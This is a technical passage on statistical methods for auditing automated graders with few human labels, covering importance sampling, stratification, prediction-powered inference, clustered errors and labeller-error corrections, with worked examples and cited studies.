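The auditor gives every output a draw probability d, with all the d's adding up to 1. Statisticians call this set of probabilities the proposal distribution. The auditor then makes n independent draws, putting each output back after drawing it. An output comes up n·d times on average, so each draw of it gets a weight of 1/(n·d):

estimated number of correct outputs = sum of y/(n·d) over the draws

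As before, y is 1 for a correct output and 0 for an incorrect one. An output drawn twice counts twice, but people only need to label it once. When n·d is small, it almost equals the inclusion probability, so the estimate is nearly the Horvitz–Thompson estimate.

Stratified sampling is the case where d is the same for every output in a group. The only other difference is that a stratified audit fixes the number of labels per group, while with independent draws that number varies by chance. This matters little in A, where, with 400 labels on rejected outputs and the second grader's flag, the estimated number of wrong rejections has a standard error of 279 with fixed numbers and 284 with independent draws.

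### The square-root rule

Let e be the predicted probability that the grader's verdict on an output is wrong. For a rejected output, this is the probability that it is correct. If the predictions are accurate, the estimated number of wrong rejections has

variance = (sum of e/d over all rejected outputs − T²)/n

where T is the true number, 970 in A. As with Neyman allocation, the variance is smallest when a slight increase in any output's draw probability would save the same amount. That saving is proportional to e/d², so the best d is proportional to √e. An output that is four times as likely to be an error should be drawn twice as often.

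Suppose A's second grader sorts the rejected outputs into four score levels, and the top two levels contain the 4,000 outputs flagged earlier. The table shows how the square-root rule allocates 400 draws.

| Share correct, e | Outputs | Correct outputs | Draws, on average | Weight per draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1,000 | 500 | 59.6 | 17 |
| 10% | 3,000 | 300 | 80.0 | 38 |
| 1% | 13,000 | 130 | 109.6 | 119 |
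| 0.05% | 80,000 | 40 | 150.8 | 530 |

The standard error of the estimated number of wrong rejections is 232, compared with 279 for the flag alone and 483 without a second grader. With another 100 labels on accepted outputs, the standard error of recall falls to 4.7 points.

Drawing in proportion to e itself would be no better here than drawing uniformly at random. If d is proportional to e raised to a power a, the sum of e/d equals the sum of e^a multiplied by the sum of e^(1 − a). Swapping a for 1 − a leaves this product unchanged, so a power of 1 gives the same standard error as a power of 0, which is uniform sampling. Powers of 0.25 and 0.75 both give a standard error of 286, but the lower power is safer because its largest weight is 311 instead of 1,351.

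*Active Risk Estimation* (Sawade, Landwehr and colleagues, 2010) derives a version of the rule for estimating a model's overall error rate, r. Its estimator divides by the sum of the weights, as the Hájek estimator does, so the best d is proportional to √(e(1 − 2r) + r²). Because of the r² term, even an output with a predicted error probability of zero has some chance of being drawn. In a test on a spam filter with an error rate of about 2.5%, 70 labels chosen this way estimated the error rate about as accurately as 200 chosen at random.

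### How the rule changes for recall and F1

A ratio needs a different proposal because a label can affect both its numerator and its denominator. Sawade, Landwehr and Scheffer (2010), in *Active Estimation of F-Measures*, derived the best proposal for a family of measures that includes precision, recall and F1. Let c be the predicted probability that an output is correct. For recall R, the rule is

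accepted outputs: d proportional to (1 − R)·√c

rejected outputs: d proportional to R·√c

For an F1 score of F, it becomes

accepted outputs: d proportional to √(c(1 − F)² + (1 − c)F²/4)

rejected outputs: d proportional to (F/2)·√c

For precision, the rejected outputs get no draws at all.

If the auditor of A knows only the average c for each verdict, these rules put 9.5% of the draws on accepted outputs for recall and 14.5% for F1. The stratified rule for recall put only 3% there because it used the numbers of accepted and rejected outputs from the grader's log, while the formula above assumes an estimator that doesn't use them. An auditor who has the log should therefore sample accepted and rejected outputs separately and use the scores only within each group.

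The formulas also contain R or F, which the auditor is trying to estimate. *Sample Efficient Model Evaluation* (Yilmaz, Hayes and colleagues, 2021) starts with a guess calculated from the model's own scores and gives a rule for any ratio of two sums. A poor guess makes the estimate less precise, but the weights keep it consistent.

### From scores to a weighted estimate

For the rejected outputs, the whole procedure has six steps:

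1. Run the second grader on every output and convert its scores to predicted error probabilities, e.
2. Raise each e to a power, usually 0.5, and divide by the sum so that the results add up to 1.
3. Mix in a uniform share λ by multiplying each result by 1 − λ and adding λ/N0.
4. Make n random draws with these probabilities and save each drawn output's d.
5. Get a gold label for every output drawn.
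6. Add up 1/(n·d) for the draws that turned out to be correct.

The first step, converting scores to error probabilities, usually needs labels from earlier audits, because a score of 0.2 rarely means that 20% of such outputs are errors. Liu's *Estimating the prevalence of rare events* describes two ways to do this: fitting a smooth curve to past labels, or grouping past scores into buckets and taking the share of errors in each. A bucket with no past errors gets a predicted probability of zero, so the auditor would never draw from it again unless part of the sample is drawn uniformly. If the past labels came from an uneven sample, they need their own weights in this calculation.

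Yilmaz and colleagues prefer Poisson sampling to drawing with replacement. Poisson sampling includes or excludes each output independently, with its own probability, so it can include an output with certainty and never picks one twice. They found that it became clearly more accurate than drawing with replacement as the labelled share of the data grew, but that the two methods perform about the same when the share is very small. An audit of 400 outputs out of 97,000 labels a share that small.

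### One label can add 2,000 to the estimate

The main danger is an error to which the second grader assigns a near-zero probability. Suppose it predicts that 1 in 60,000 of the outputs at A's lowest score level is correct, when the true share is 1 in 2,000. The square-root rule then draws each of these outputs with a probability of about 1/2,000, so each correct one drawn adds 2,000 to the estimate of a total whose true value is 970.

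In about 98% of such audits, the auditor would find no correct output at this level and would estimate 930 wrong rejections on average. In the other 2%, the auditor would usually find one and estimate around 2,930, which would lower the recall estimate from about 74% to 48%. The estimate of wrong rejections is still unbiased, but its standard error is 319 instead of 232. The auditor would usually not notice this increase, because the standard error calculated from an audit that misses these outputs would typically be about 150.

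Sawade and colleagues saw this problem with a naive Bayes classifier, a simple model whose probabilities are often far too extreme. The proposal rarely selected the mistakes that the classifier made with great confidence, so importance sampling gave worse estimates than random sampling.

The uniform share in step 3 limits the damage from inaccurate scores by keeping every output's d at or above λ/N0 and every weight at or below N0/(nλ). With λ = 0.2, the weight for the lowest level falls from 2,000 to 816 and the standard error from 319 to 243. If the scores are accurate, the uniform share raises the standard error only from 232 to 236. It introduces no bias in either case. Liu suggests a share between 0.1 and 0.5.

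Yilmaz and colleagues instead pull every score towards one half by taking 90% of it and adding 5 percentage points. This suits their main experiment, in which a tenth of the images were positive, but it is too cautious for A. Even the least suspicious outputs would get a predicted probability of 5%, so the auditor would draw far too many of them, and the standard error would be 354.

Some auditors also limit the weights after drawing the sample. Capping them at 500 in the overconfident case would reduce the standard error from 319 to 165. But the 40 wrong rejections at the lowest level would add only 10 to the estimate on average, making it 30 too low. The cap is worthwhile here only because that level contains so few errors. If it contained 400, the estimate would be 300 too low, and in about four audits out of five the sample would include none of those errors, so the auditor would have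 no sign of the problem.

Poms, Sarukkai and colleagues (2021), in *Low-Shot Validation*, make a more extreme version of this tradeoff. When positive examples are rare, they draw only from the top of the score ranking, at least in the early rounds. They concede that this can miss errors lower in the ranking, but in their tests the drop in variance far outweighed the bias.

A common check for extreme weights is the effective sample size:

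effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

The effective sample size equals the number of draws when all weights are equal and falls when a few dominate. For 400 draws in A, it is about 213 with accurate scores, 58 with overconfident scores, and 141 with overconfident scores plus a uniform share of 0.2. The auditor could spot the problem from the fall to 58 before anyone labelled an output.

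But this number doesn't measure how precise the target estimate is. With accurate scores, the 400 draws estimate the number of wrong rejections as precisely as about 1,700 random labels would. The auditor gets a better guide by applying the formula only to the draws that turned out to be correct, which gives about 17, compared with 4 for a random sample of 400. For recall, the variance formula of Poms and colleagues includes a correction based on this second number. The correction increases the variance when a few correct outputs carry most of the weight.

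### Learning the proposal during the audit

If nobody has calibrated the scores, the auditor can do so while labelling. In the method of Poms and colleagues, the auditor labels a batch of 10 outputs, uses the labels to recalibrate the scores, computes a new proposal and draws a batch twice as large. The recalibration uses isotonic regression, which fits a curve that never falls as the score increases.

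The method was tested on image classifiers for 1,000 categories in ImageNet, a standard image collection. Each category was rare, and the goal was to estimate the F1 score. The method beat the alternatives when labels were scarce, typically fewer than 300, and sometimes needed only a tenth as many labels as they did. Recalibrating the scores and choosing which images to label worked better together than either did alone. With fewer than 100 labels, recalibrating the scores but drawing images at random was no better than random sampling alone.

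Poms and colleagues report a mean squared error below 0.01 with fewer than 100 labels, which still allows a typical error of up to 10 points in F1. That may be accurate enough to detect a failing classifier, but not to compare two good ones.

Marchant and Rubinstein developed a more general adaptive method. It works for any measure that can be calculated from averages, including a whole precision-recall curve, and updates its predicted label probabilities after each batch. They recommend small batches because frequent updates improve the proposal, but small batches limit how many people can label at once.

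Marchant and Rubinstein compared the method with four others on seven datasets, repeating each experiment 1,000 times. After 2,000 labels, its F1 estimates were the best or tied for best on six of the seven. On a product-matching task with more than 1,000 non-matches for every match, random and stratified sampling had mean squared errors at least ten times as large as the method's. But adapting the proposal distribution gained little over keeping it fixed when the initial scores were accurate, and random and stratified sampling were competitive when the classes were more balanced.

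These results understate how well stratified sampling can work, because the stratified method in the comparison divided labels in proportion to stratum size. As the second grader's flag showed in A, that division wastes most of the benefit of informative strata. The experiments show that uneven sampling rates help when errors are rare, but not that the rates need to differ between individual outputs instead of between strata.

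### Combining strata with importance sampling

An auditor can also draw outputs in proportion to their scores within each stratum. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro tested their version, which allocates labels to strata in proportion to their size, on six datasets. They measured relative efficiency, which is the mean squared error of random sampling divided by their method's. A value of 2 means random sampling would need about twice as many labels to reach the same error.

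| Dataset (error rate) | Labels | Strata only | Importance sampling only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, handwritten digits (1.0%) | 100 | 0.95 | 7.84 | 8.97 |
| Breast cancer (2.5%) | 50 | 1.24 | 0.92 | 1.65 |
| Company data (0.4%) | 500 | 2.57 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Company data (0.4%) | 2,500 | 2.43 | 4.86 | 4.53 |
| CIFAR10, photographs (18.8%) | 200 | 1.01 | 1.12 | 1.66 |
| Credit default (18.9%) | 500 | 1.11 | 1.02 | 1.42 |
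| Digits, pen-written (3.8%) | 80 | – | 3.44 | 2.20 |

The largest gains are on the two datasets with the fewest errors. On the breast cancer data, importance sampling did worse than random sampling on its own but better when combined with strata. That test set has only 285 cases and about seven errors, though, so the result may not hold for other data. The gains on the credit default data disappeared with 2,000 labels, when none of the three methods beat random sampling.

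The choice of power mattered more than the choice between the last two columns. The MNIST figures are for a power of 0.25. Increasing the power to 0.5 raised the efficiency of importance sampling alone from 7.84 to 12.56, and that of the combined method from 8.97 to 14.36. Both then beat an adaptive method, which reached 10.31. The improvement agrees with the square-root rule.

On Digits, the strata may have done harm because they were partly based on the classifier's confidence, which also determined the draw probabilities. Allocating labels in proportion to stratum size undoes some of the extra sampling of doubtful cases. The same would happen in A if the strata were the flagged and unflagged outputs. With size-proportional labels and score-based draws within each stratum, the standard error for wrong rejections would be 390, compared with 232 for importance sampling alone. Allocating labels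 in proportion to each stratum's sum of √e would reduce the standard error to 227.

Marsigli and Lopez de Haro also give a theorem on when the combined method beats importance sampling. The proof assumes that the average weighted error within a stratum equals the stratum's error rate, which holds only if importance sampling would draw from each stratum in proportion to its size. The experiments are therefore better evidence than the theorem.

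### YouTube's estimates of violating videos

YouTube uses importance sampling to estimate what share of its videos break its rules. Liu explains that about 100 violating videos are needed to estimate the rate to within 20% of its value, but uniform samples often contain no examples of the rarer violations. Reviewers therefore check a sample that favours videos that a classifier scored highly. The estimate can also be of the share of views, with each video weighted by how often people watch it.

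YouTube post-stratifies the final estimate by score group, which also helps when some reviews are late. Moderators may check high-scoring videos first to remove violations quickly, which would leave too many high scores among the finished reviews. Weighting by group corrects this, provided that within each group, violating videos are no more likely than others to be missing a review.

Liu reports that the method more than tripled the number of violating videos in the sample and narrowed the confidence interval by over 30%. Uniform sampling would need about twice as many labels to narrow the interval by 30%. Tripling the number of violating videos would have narrowed it by about 42% if they had all had equal weight, so uneven weights probably reduced the gain.

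YouTube's scores also lose accuracy over time, because people who break the rules learn to upload videos that the classifier misses. Liu's remedies are to calibrate the scores on recent labels and to draw a share of the sample uniformly at random. An auditor of a reward grader should expect its scores to lose accuracy in a similar way during training.

### When strata are the safer choice

Poorly calibrated scores are a strong reason to prefer a few broad strata, which need only a rough ranking of the outputs. If A's auditor puts 115 labels on flagged outputs and 285 on unflagged ones, no weight exceeds 326, however small the predicted probabilities are. The standard error stays at 279, compared with 319 for importance sampling with the overconfident scores. This protection depends on the sampling rates, and narrow strata with rates calculated from the same bad scores would bring back the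 weight of 2,000.

Even when scores are accurate, the auditor may gain nothing by giving each output its own draw probability. Using A's four score levels as strata, with Neyman allocation, gives a standard error of 224, slightly better than the 232 from importance sampling. Individual draw probabilities are more useful when the scores are reliable but vary widely within strata, even with as many strata as the auditor can manage.

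Strata are also easier to use when the audit has several targets. Yilmaz and colleagues found that the best proposal for estimating each measure was always the one designed for it. A proposal designed for precision is useless for estimating recall because it never draws a rejected output. With strata, the auditor can see how many labels each group will get and set a minimum.

The same applies to labels the auditor wants to reuse. For a quantity unrelated to the score, such as the share of rejected outputs that are cut off before the end, the effective sample size is a fair guide to precision. The 400 labels have an effective sample size of about 309 in the two-stratum design and 213 in the score-based one. Marchant and Rubinstein recommend mixing in a share of uniform draws if reuse is likely. Reuse can still work reasonably well when the new question is similar to the old one. When Poms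 and colleagues used labels chosen for one image model to evaluate another, the mean squared error at most doubled.

Some graders are hand-written programs with no score. For such cases, Katariya, Iyer and Sarawagi, in *Active Evaluation of Classifiers on Large Datasets*, learn the strata from the labels, using features of each item and the classifier's decision on it. As labels arrive, their method regroups the items so that the classifier is about equally accurate on all items in a stratum. To guard against overfitting, it uses one part of the labels to form the strata and another to estimate the accuracy within them. Across several tasks, the method reduced the error in the accuracy estimate by 15% to 62% compared with earlier methods.

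## How far can a second grader replace human labels?

So far, the second grader has only helped choose which outputs people label, but its verdicts can also go into the estimate. In example A, it accepts 4,000 of the 97,000 rejected outputs, so an auditor who trusted it completely would report 4,000 wrong rejections, when the true number is 970. But the auditor can use human labels to estimate how far off the second grader is and correct its count.

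### Correcting the second grader's count

Let z be 1 if the second grader accepts an output and 0 if it doesn't. As before, y is the gold label and π is the inclusion probability. The difference estimator is

estimated number of correct outputs = sum of z over all outputs + sum of (y − z)/π over the audited outputs

Suppose the auditor of A labels 400 rejected outputs drawn uniformly, so each represents 242.5 rejected outputs. On average, the sample contains 13.2 incorrect outputs that the second grader accepted and 0.7 correct ones that it rejected. The weighted gap is (0.7 − 13.2) × 242.5, or about −3,030. Adding this to 4,000 gives 970.

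The estimate is unbiased even if the second grader is useless. The second sum is a Horvitz–Thompson estimate, so on average it equals the total of y minus the total of z, and adding the total of z leaves the total of y. This works for any z fixed before the audit, including coin flips, but not if the auditor tuned the second grader on the same gold labels.

Survey statisticians have used this estimator since the 1970s. Machine-learning researchers now use it under the name prediction-powered inference, or PPI, as Mozer (2026) points out in *PPI is the Difference Estimator*. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), which introduced the name, itself identifies its estimator of an average as the difference estimator.

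Mozer also warns against using one pooled correction for groups in which the second grader errs differently. Suppose the second grader accepts 88% of A's accepted outputs, 2 points below the true precision, and its acceptance rate among the rejected outputs is 3.1 points too high. The pooled correction, averaged over all outputs, is about −3 points, so it would lower the precision estimate to 85% instead of raising it to 90%. More labels wouldn't fix this, because the auditor needs a separate correction for each of A's verdicts.

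### When the correction makes things worse

The precision of the difference estimator depends on how much y − z varies. In A, the second grader disagrees with the gold label on 3,370 rejected outputs, while only 970 rejected outputs are correct. The estimated number of wrong rejections therefore has a standard error of 891, compared with 483 if the auditor ignores the second grader. *Direct domain estimation via regression-tree-assisted estimators in the production of official statistics* (2026) describes the variance as approaching that of the Horvitz–Thompson estimator when predictions are poor, but here it is 3.4 times as large.

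The trouble is that the estimator starts by counting every flagged output as correct, when only one in five is. A later version, PPI++, multiplies z by a factor λ. The best λ in A is 0.198, which is the share of correct outputs among the flagged ones minus the share among the unflagged. With the best λ and many more outputs than labels,

variance = (1 − ρ²) × variance without the second grader

where ρ is the correlation between the second grader's verdicts and the gold labels. For uniformly drawn labels and yes-or-no verdicts, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that no unbiased estimator can do better without using other information about the outputs.

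Among A's rejected outputs, ρ is 0.40, so the correction removes only 16% of the variance. Using the same flag to decide where to sample cuts the variance to a third.

### The same information in the design

The table compares ways of using the second grader with 400 labels on A's rejected outputs. The rows with scores use the four score levels from the section on importance sampling and assume the auditor knows the share of correct outputs at each level.

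| Use of the second grader | Standard error of wrong rejections |
|---|---|
| None | 483 |
| Flag as a correction, λ = 1 | 891 |
| Flag as a correction, best λ | 443 |
| Scores as a correction, best λ | 409 |
| Flag as strata, Neyman allocation | 279 |
| Flag as strata, scores as a correction | 270 |
| Score levels as strata, Neyman allocation | 224 |

Correcting with the second grader's verdicts can't change which outputs people have already labelled. A uniform sample of 400 contains only about 4 correct outputs, compared with 24 under Neyman allocation.

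For a yes-or-no flag, the correction with the best λ is equivalent to stratifying by the flag and labelling both strata at the same rate. Once the auditor has stratified by the flag, correcting with it adds nothing, because every output in a stratum has the same flag.

The design has an advantage because errors are rare. Suppose instead that half the rejected outputs were correct, and that the second grader was right about 85% of the correct outputs and 85% of the incorrect ones. The correction and the strata would then each halve the variance, but the gold labels would vary equally in both strata, so there would be no reason to sample one more heavily. In B, where errors are rare among accepted outputs, the pattern is the same as in A. The flag on accepted outputs removes 22% of the variance when used as a correction and 60% when used to define strata.

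### Combining strata with the correction

An auditor can use the second grader both to define strata and to correct the estimate within them, if its scores vary within strata. Fisch, Maynez and colleagues (2024) introduced this combination for PPI in *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation*. They divide outputs into strata by the second grader's score, give each stratum its own λ, and allocate labels in proportion to stratum size times the standard deviation of y − λz, where y is the human label and z is the second grader's score. They estimate this standard deviation before labelling from the second grader's confidence. On 2,727 machine-written summaries, their method with 300 human ratings gave about as narrow an interval as 600 ratings without the second grader. This comparison doesn't separate the effect of the strata from that of the correction.

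Combining stratified sampling with a second grader changes what makes a good stratum. Mozer, Pashley and Miratrix (2026), in *Stratified Sampling for Model-Assisted Estimation with Surrogate Outcomes*, derive the exact variance for randomised trials in which people score only some of the essays and a language model scores them all. They show that strata help when the second grader's average error differs between them, for example because it scores long answers too high and short ones too low. It doesn't matter whether the gold labels within a stratum are alike.

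Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, measured how much a correction helps with and without score strata. They hid the human labels in three collections of preference judgements and in the outputs of 19 question-answering systems, then simulated audits that revealed a quarter of the labels. Without score strata, a correction reduced the squared error on the preference data by 5% to 38%. With ten score strata, even the best possible linear correction, calculated from all the human labels, reduced the error by only another 1.0% to 5.3% across all the data. When they estimated a separate λ for each stratum from the sampled preference labels, the error rose by 3% to 9%, because each stratum had too few labels.

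The effect of unequal sampling varied much more. Liu and colleagues gave more labels to strata where the second grader's probabilities implied more uncertainty. This lowered the squared error by 49.5% for one question-answering system and raised it by 71.7% for another, compared with labelling all strata at the same rate. For the system whose error rose, the second grader was almost certain that the highest-scoring answers were good, so the rule gave them 5 labels instead of 25. But people judged 23% of those answers to be bad.

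They therefore recommend starting with score strata and equal sampling rates. That advice is too cautious for errors as rare as A's, because equal rates would give a standard error of 443 with the flag, the same as the correction gives. When scores are overconfident, it is better to sample suspicious outputs more heavily but set a minimum for every stratum. Liu and colleagues also found that making the second grader's probabilities less extreme before allocating labels reduced the error in 20 of 27 cases.

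### How many human labels are still needed?

In *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, Jane Paik Kim (2026) uses the variance formula to calculate sample size. If an evaluation would need n* human labels without a second grader, it needs at least n*(1 − ρ²) with one, however many outputs the second grader judges. For n* = 200 and ρ² = 0.7, that minimum is 60. The evaluation needs 65 human labels with 2,000 automated judgements, and about 92 with 400.

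In A, the correction would reduce the 1,200 uniform labels needed to match 400 labels divided by the flag only to about 1,010.

Kim also considers two groups in which the second grader's reliability differs. With 500 outputs in each group and ρ² of 0.8 and 0.3, the best division uses 94 labels, 33 from the first group and 61 from the second. A poor division of 150 and 45 needs more than twice as many labels for the same precision. However, the best division saves little compared with sampling both groups at the same rate. The largest saving was 12.9%, when ρ² was 0.8 in one group and 0.1 in the other.

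Those savings are small partly because the calculation assumes that gold labels have the same variance in both groups. In A, the variance is almost 90 times as large among flagged outputs as among unflagged ones, so unequal sampling helps much more there.

Another way to save labels is to restrict the second grader's assumed error rates to a plausible range. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates a model's failure rate together with the second grader's detection and false-alarm rates, restricting those two rates to 75% credible intervals calculated from the human-labelled sample. In tests on toxic comments and unsafe chatbot responses, this lowered the squared error by up to about 9% compared with other unstratified methods. A stratified version lowered it by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative, with the largest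 gains when labels were few.

The method introduces some bias, and a wrong limit could badly distort the estimate when errors are rare. Shen and colleagues show that the false-alarm rate matters most in that case. In A, the second grader accepts 3.3% of the incorrect rejected outputs. If the auditor fixed that rate at 2.3%, the method would estimate more than 2,000 wrong rejections instead of 970. Intervals based on the audit are safer than a fixed value because they widen when labels are scarce.

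Choi and colleagues compared direct auditing with a method that uses human labels only to measure a second grader's error rates, then uses those rates to correct the second grader's acceptance rate. Eight models judged one another's multiple-choice answers, making 56 pairs. On the text benchmark, using the second grader reduced the number of human labels needed in only 6 pairs. In the best of these, direct auditing needed 1.45 times as many labels. On a benchmark with images, using the second grader didn't reduce the number for any pair. One model judged 84% of another's answers correctly, but using it would have required four times as many human labels as direct auditing.

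The comparison favours the second grader in one respect, since it assumes that the auditor can choose how many correct and incorrect outputs to label without the work of finding them. It also leaves out the benefit of stratifying the direct audit. But some of the poor results come from the correction method. By the same formula, A's second grader would need about five times as many labels as uniform sampling, whereas the difference estimator with the best λ needs 16% fewer.

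The cost of running the second grader reduces the savings further. For the six successful pairs, Choi and colleagues calculate that using the second grader would save money only if a human label cost more than about $0.09 to $21.55, depending on the pair.

### The factor-of-two limit

Dorner and colleagues prove a limit on how much a correction can save. If the second grader is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no unbiased method can reduce the number of gold labels by more than half. The theorem assumes that:

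- gold labels and the second grader's verdicts are yes-or-no;
- the auditor draws the labelled outputs uniformly at random;
- the second grader agrees with the gold labels at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model is correct.

Under these conditions, ρ² is at most 0.5. Roughly speaking, the second grader makes at least as many mistakes as there are failures for it to find. In experiments on a multiple-choice knowledge test, the possible saving in human labels exceeded a factor of two only when leading models judged a much weaker one.

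High agreement with the gold labels doesn't guarantee that a second grader will reduce the number of human labels needed. A second grader that rejected every output A rejected would agree with 99% of the gold labels, but its verdicts would contain no information about which of those outputs are correct.

To apply the theorem to outputs with one verdict, the auditor can replace the model's score with the share of those outputs that are correct. For B's accepted outputs, that share is 98%, and the second grader agrees with 95.9% of the gold labels, so the limit applies. The limit also applies to A's rejected outputs, because the auditor can count incorrect outputs as successes. This makes the share 99% instead of 1%, which meets the third condition, and changes neither the 96.5% agreement nor ρ².

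More generally, the limit applies within a verdict whenever the second grader makes at least as many mistakes on those outputs as the first. This is true of A's rejected outputs, where the second grader makes 3,370 mistakes and the first makes 970. A second grader could more easily make fewer mistakes than the first on A's accepted outputs, 10% of which are incorrect. If it misjudged only 5% of these outputs, it would make half as many mistakes as the first, and Dorner and colleagues show that the limit would then double to a factor of four.

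The limit doesn't apply to unequal sampling, so the flag can cut the variance in A to a third even though the second grader is less accurate than the first. Dorner and colleagues acknowledge that stratified methods may save more, but the formula with ρ² still limits the correction within each stratum. When they treated the knowledge test's 57 subjects as strata and had GPT-4 judge two stronger models, the possible saving from the correction stayed below a factor of two in every subject.

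Even when a second grader is accurate enough that the limit doesn't apply, it can be more useful for choosing the sample than for correcting the estimate. If A's second grader flagged only 1,000 rejected outputs, 800 of them correct, it would make 370 mistakes, compared with the first grader's 970. The correction would then reduce the variance 2.9-fold, but using the flag to form strata would reduce it 4.7-fold.

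## What makes a weighted audit look more certain than it is?

The standard errors calculated so far account only for chance in which outputs the auditor drew. Extreme weights can make them understate even that, as happened with overconfident scores. More ordinary problems can make an interval several times too narrow or centre it on the wrong value.

### Outputs from one prompt share errors

Graders often repeat a mistake on the same prompt. When they do, labelling several outputs from that prompt adds little information beyond the first label, although it saves time because the labeller has to read the problem only once.

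Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, measured how strongly grader errors correlate within 24,998 groups of eight outputs that a small language model wrote for mathematics prompts. (GRPO is a training method that compares the outputs in a group, as described earlier.) The correlation was 0.53 (95% interval 0.50 to 0.56). A correlation of 0 would mean that errors on the same prompt are no more alike than errors on different prompts, and 1 would mean that the grader gets whole groups right or wrong.

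The design effect is the factor by which a sampling plan raises the variance compared with the same number of independent labels. For m outputs per prompt and a correlation of ρ,

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

With eight outputs this is 1 + 7 × 0.53, or 4.7, so eight labels carry the information of about 1.7 independent ones.

Xin cautions that shared difficulty may explain part of the correlation. If the grader errs more often on hard prompts, its errors will cluster by prompt even if they are independent within each prompt. The cause of the correlation matters for theories of training, but an auditor loses the same amount of information either way. A bigger caveat for auditors is that Xin calculated the correlation from the grader's verdicts and reference answers, so human labels might give a different figure.

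The correlation also varied with the form of the answer, from about zero for answers with text units to 0.47 for fractions and 0.69 for square roots. The correlation can go undetected in a small sample. For answers that were large numbers, the estimate was 0 with 29 groups and 0.66 with 243.

The table shows what would happen to A's recall estimate if wrong rejections were correlated at 0.53. Each audit has 100 labels on accepted outputs and 400 on rejected ones, and does not use the second grader's flag.

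| Rejected outputs labelled per prompt | Prompts | Design effect | Equivalent independent labels | Standard error of recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 1.0 | 400 | 9.7 |
| 2 | 200 | 1.5 | 261 | 12.0 |
| 4 | 100 | 2.6 | 154 | 15.6 |
| 8 | 50 | 4.7 | 85 | 21.0 |

Drawing individual outputs at random within each verdict avoids most of this loss. If A's outputs came from 12,500 prompts with eight outputs each, a random sample of 400 rejected outputs would include only about six pairs from the same prompt. An auditor who instead draws prompts first, then one rejected output from each, has to adjust the weights, because a prompt's only rejected output is eight times as likely to be selected as any one output from a prompt with eight rejected outputs.

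Labelling two outputs per prompt can still save time if reading the problem takes most of the time. If a prompt takes a minutes to understand and each output takes b minutes to judge, the most efficient number of outputs per prompt is √(a(1 − ρ)/(b·ρ)), where ρ is the correlation. With 8 minutes per prompt, 2 minutes per output and a correlation of 0.53, the formula gives 1.9. For the same precision, labelling two outputs per prompt would take 8% less time than labelling one, and labelling all eight would take 41% more time than labelling one.

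In Zhang's audit, 47.6% of the 2,821 programs that failed extra tests were definitely wrong. Treating the programs as independent would give this share a margin of about ±2 points. Zhang accounted for clustering by resampling whole tasks and got an interval from 36.4% to 60.5%, about as wide as 66 independent labels would give.

Zhang examined every one of those programs, so the wide interval describes only how much the share might change with a different set of tasks. For a second model, Zhang calculated a narrower 90% interval, 43.2% to 47.5%, from the variation between five training runs. All five runs used the same 250 tasks, so that interval leaves out variation from the choice of tasks.

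To resample by prompt, the auditor draws prompts from the sample with replacement, keeps all the labels and weights for each, and recalculates the estimate. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. The bootstrap that Shang and colleagues describe resamples individual outputs, so it would not account for the clustering.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends calculating standard errors from each question's average score instead of from individual answers. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing model evaluations, cites Miller for the finding that standard errors can be more than three times as large when they account for repeated answers.

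These corrections still understate the uncertainty when there are few prompts. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of the cultural values that language models express, cites a usual minimum of about 50 clusters. With 11 to 20 clusters, tests meant to give false alarms 5% of the time do so 8% to 12% of the time. For small samples, Bowyer and colleagues propose a Bayesian model that gives each group of questions its own success rate.

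### Label mistakes count for more among rejected outputs

Only one in 100 of A's rejected outputs is correct, so mistakenly passing even a few of the other 99 can greatly change the result. If labellers pass 1% of the incorrect outputs, they will count about 960 of them as wrong rejections, on top of the 970 real ones. The measured false omission rate then doubles to 2.0%, and estimated recall falls from 73.6% to 58.3%. Labelling more outputs would narrow the interval around these estimates without correcting the error.

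In A, labellers who fail correct outputs do much less harm than labellers who pass incorrect ones. If they failed 10% of correct outputs, whatever the grader's verdict, the numerator and denominator of recall would shrink by the same proportion and recall wouldn't change. Strict labellers are the problem in B, where failing just 1% of correct outputs would add about 950 correct outputs to the 1,940 counted as wrong acceptances and raise the measured false-positive rate from 44.7% to 54.6%.

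Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe the same problem at Pinterest, where a language model labels a weighted sample of posts. When 0.1% of what users see breaks a rule, a labeller that wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest will produce about half of all the violations it reports. They give a standard correction, due to Rogan and Gladen:

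true rate = (measured rate − f)/(r − f)

Here r is the share of correct outputs that labellers pass, and f is the share of incorrect outputs that they pass. For A's rejected outputs, with r at 100% and f at 1%, the correction recovers the true rate of 1%, but only if f is known precisely. An auditor who put f at 0.5% would get a recall of 65%, while one who put it at 1.5% would get 85%. Estimating f with a standard error of half a percentage point would take about 400 outputs known to be incorrect.

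Pinterest applies the correction only when f reaches about a tenth of the measured rate or when the labeller's bias could be mistaken for a real trend. It estimates both error rates on subsamples from the same weighted design, because a convenient test set may contain easier cases. When the measured rate jumps, experts recheck the positives that most affect the rate.

Rechecking positives is also the protection that adds the least work to an audit of a grader. In A, labelling 400 rejected outputs would produce about eight positives, half of them false, so rechecking them takes only about eight more labels. If the second labeller also passes 1% of incorrect outputs, but not the same ones, estimated recall returns to 73.4%. If the second labeller passes half of the false positives, estimated recall recovers only to 65%.

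The second labeller should see neither the first label nor any argument for changing it. In one evaluation of legal document search, adjudicators upheld 78% of appeals against labels when the appeals came with reasons. The next year, adjudicators couldn't tell which documents were under appeal, and they upheld only 38% of appeals.

Rechecking the finds can't recover correct outputs that the first labeller failed, so the auditor should also relabel a random sample of the negatives. This will expose a large problem, such as labellers who fail every unusual answer format, but it won't catch a small one. Even if a second labeller confirms all 100 negatives in a sample, up to 3% of all negatives could still be correct, which would be about 2,900 outputs in A.

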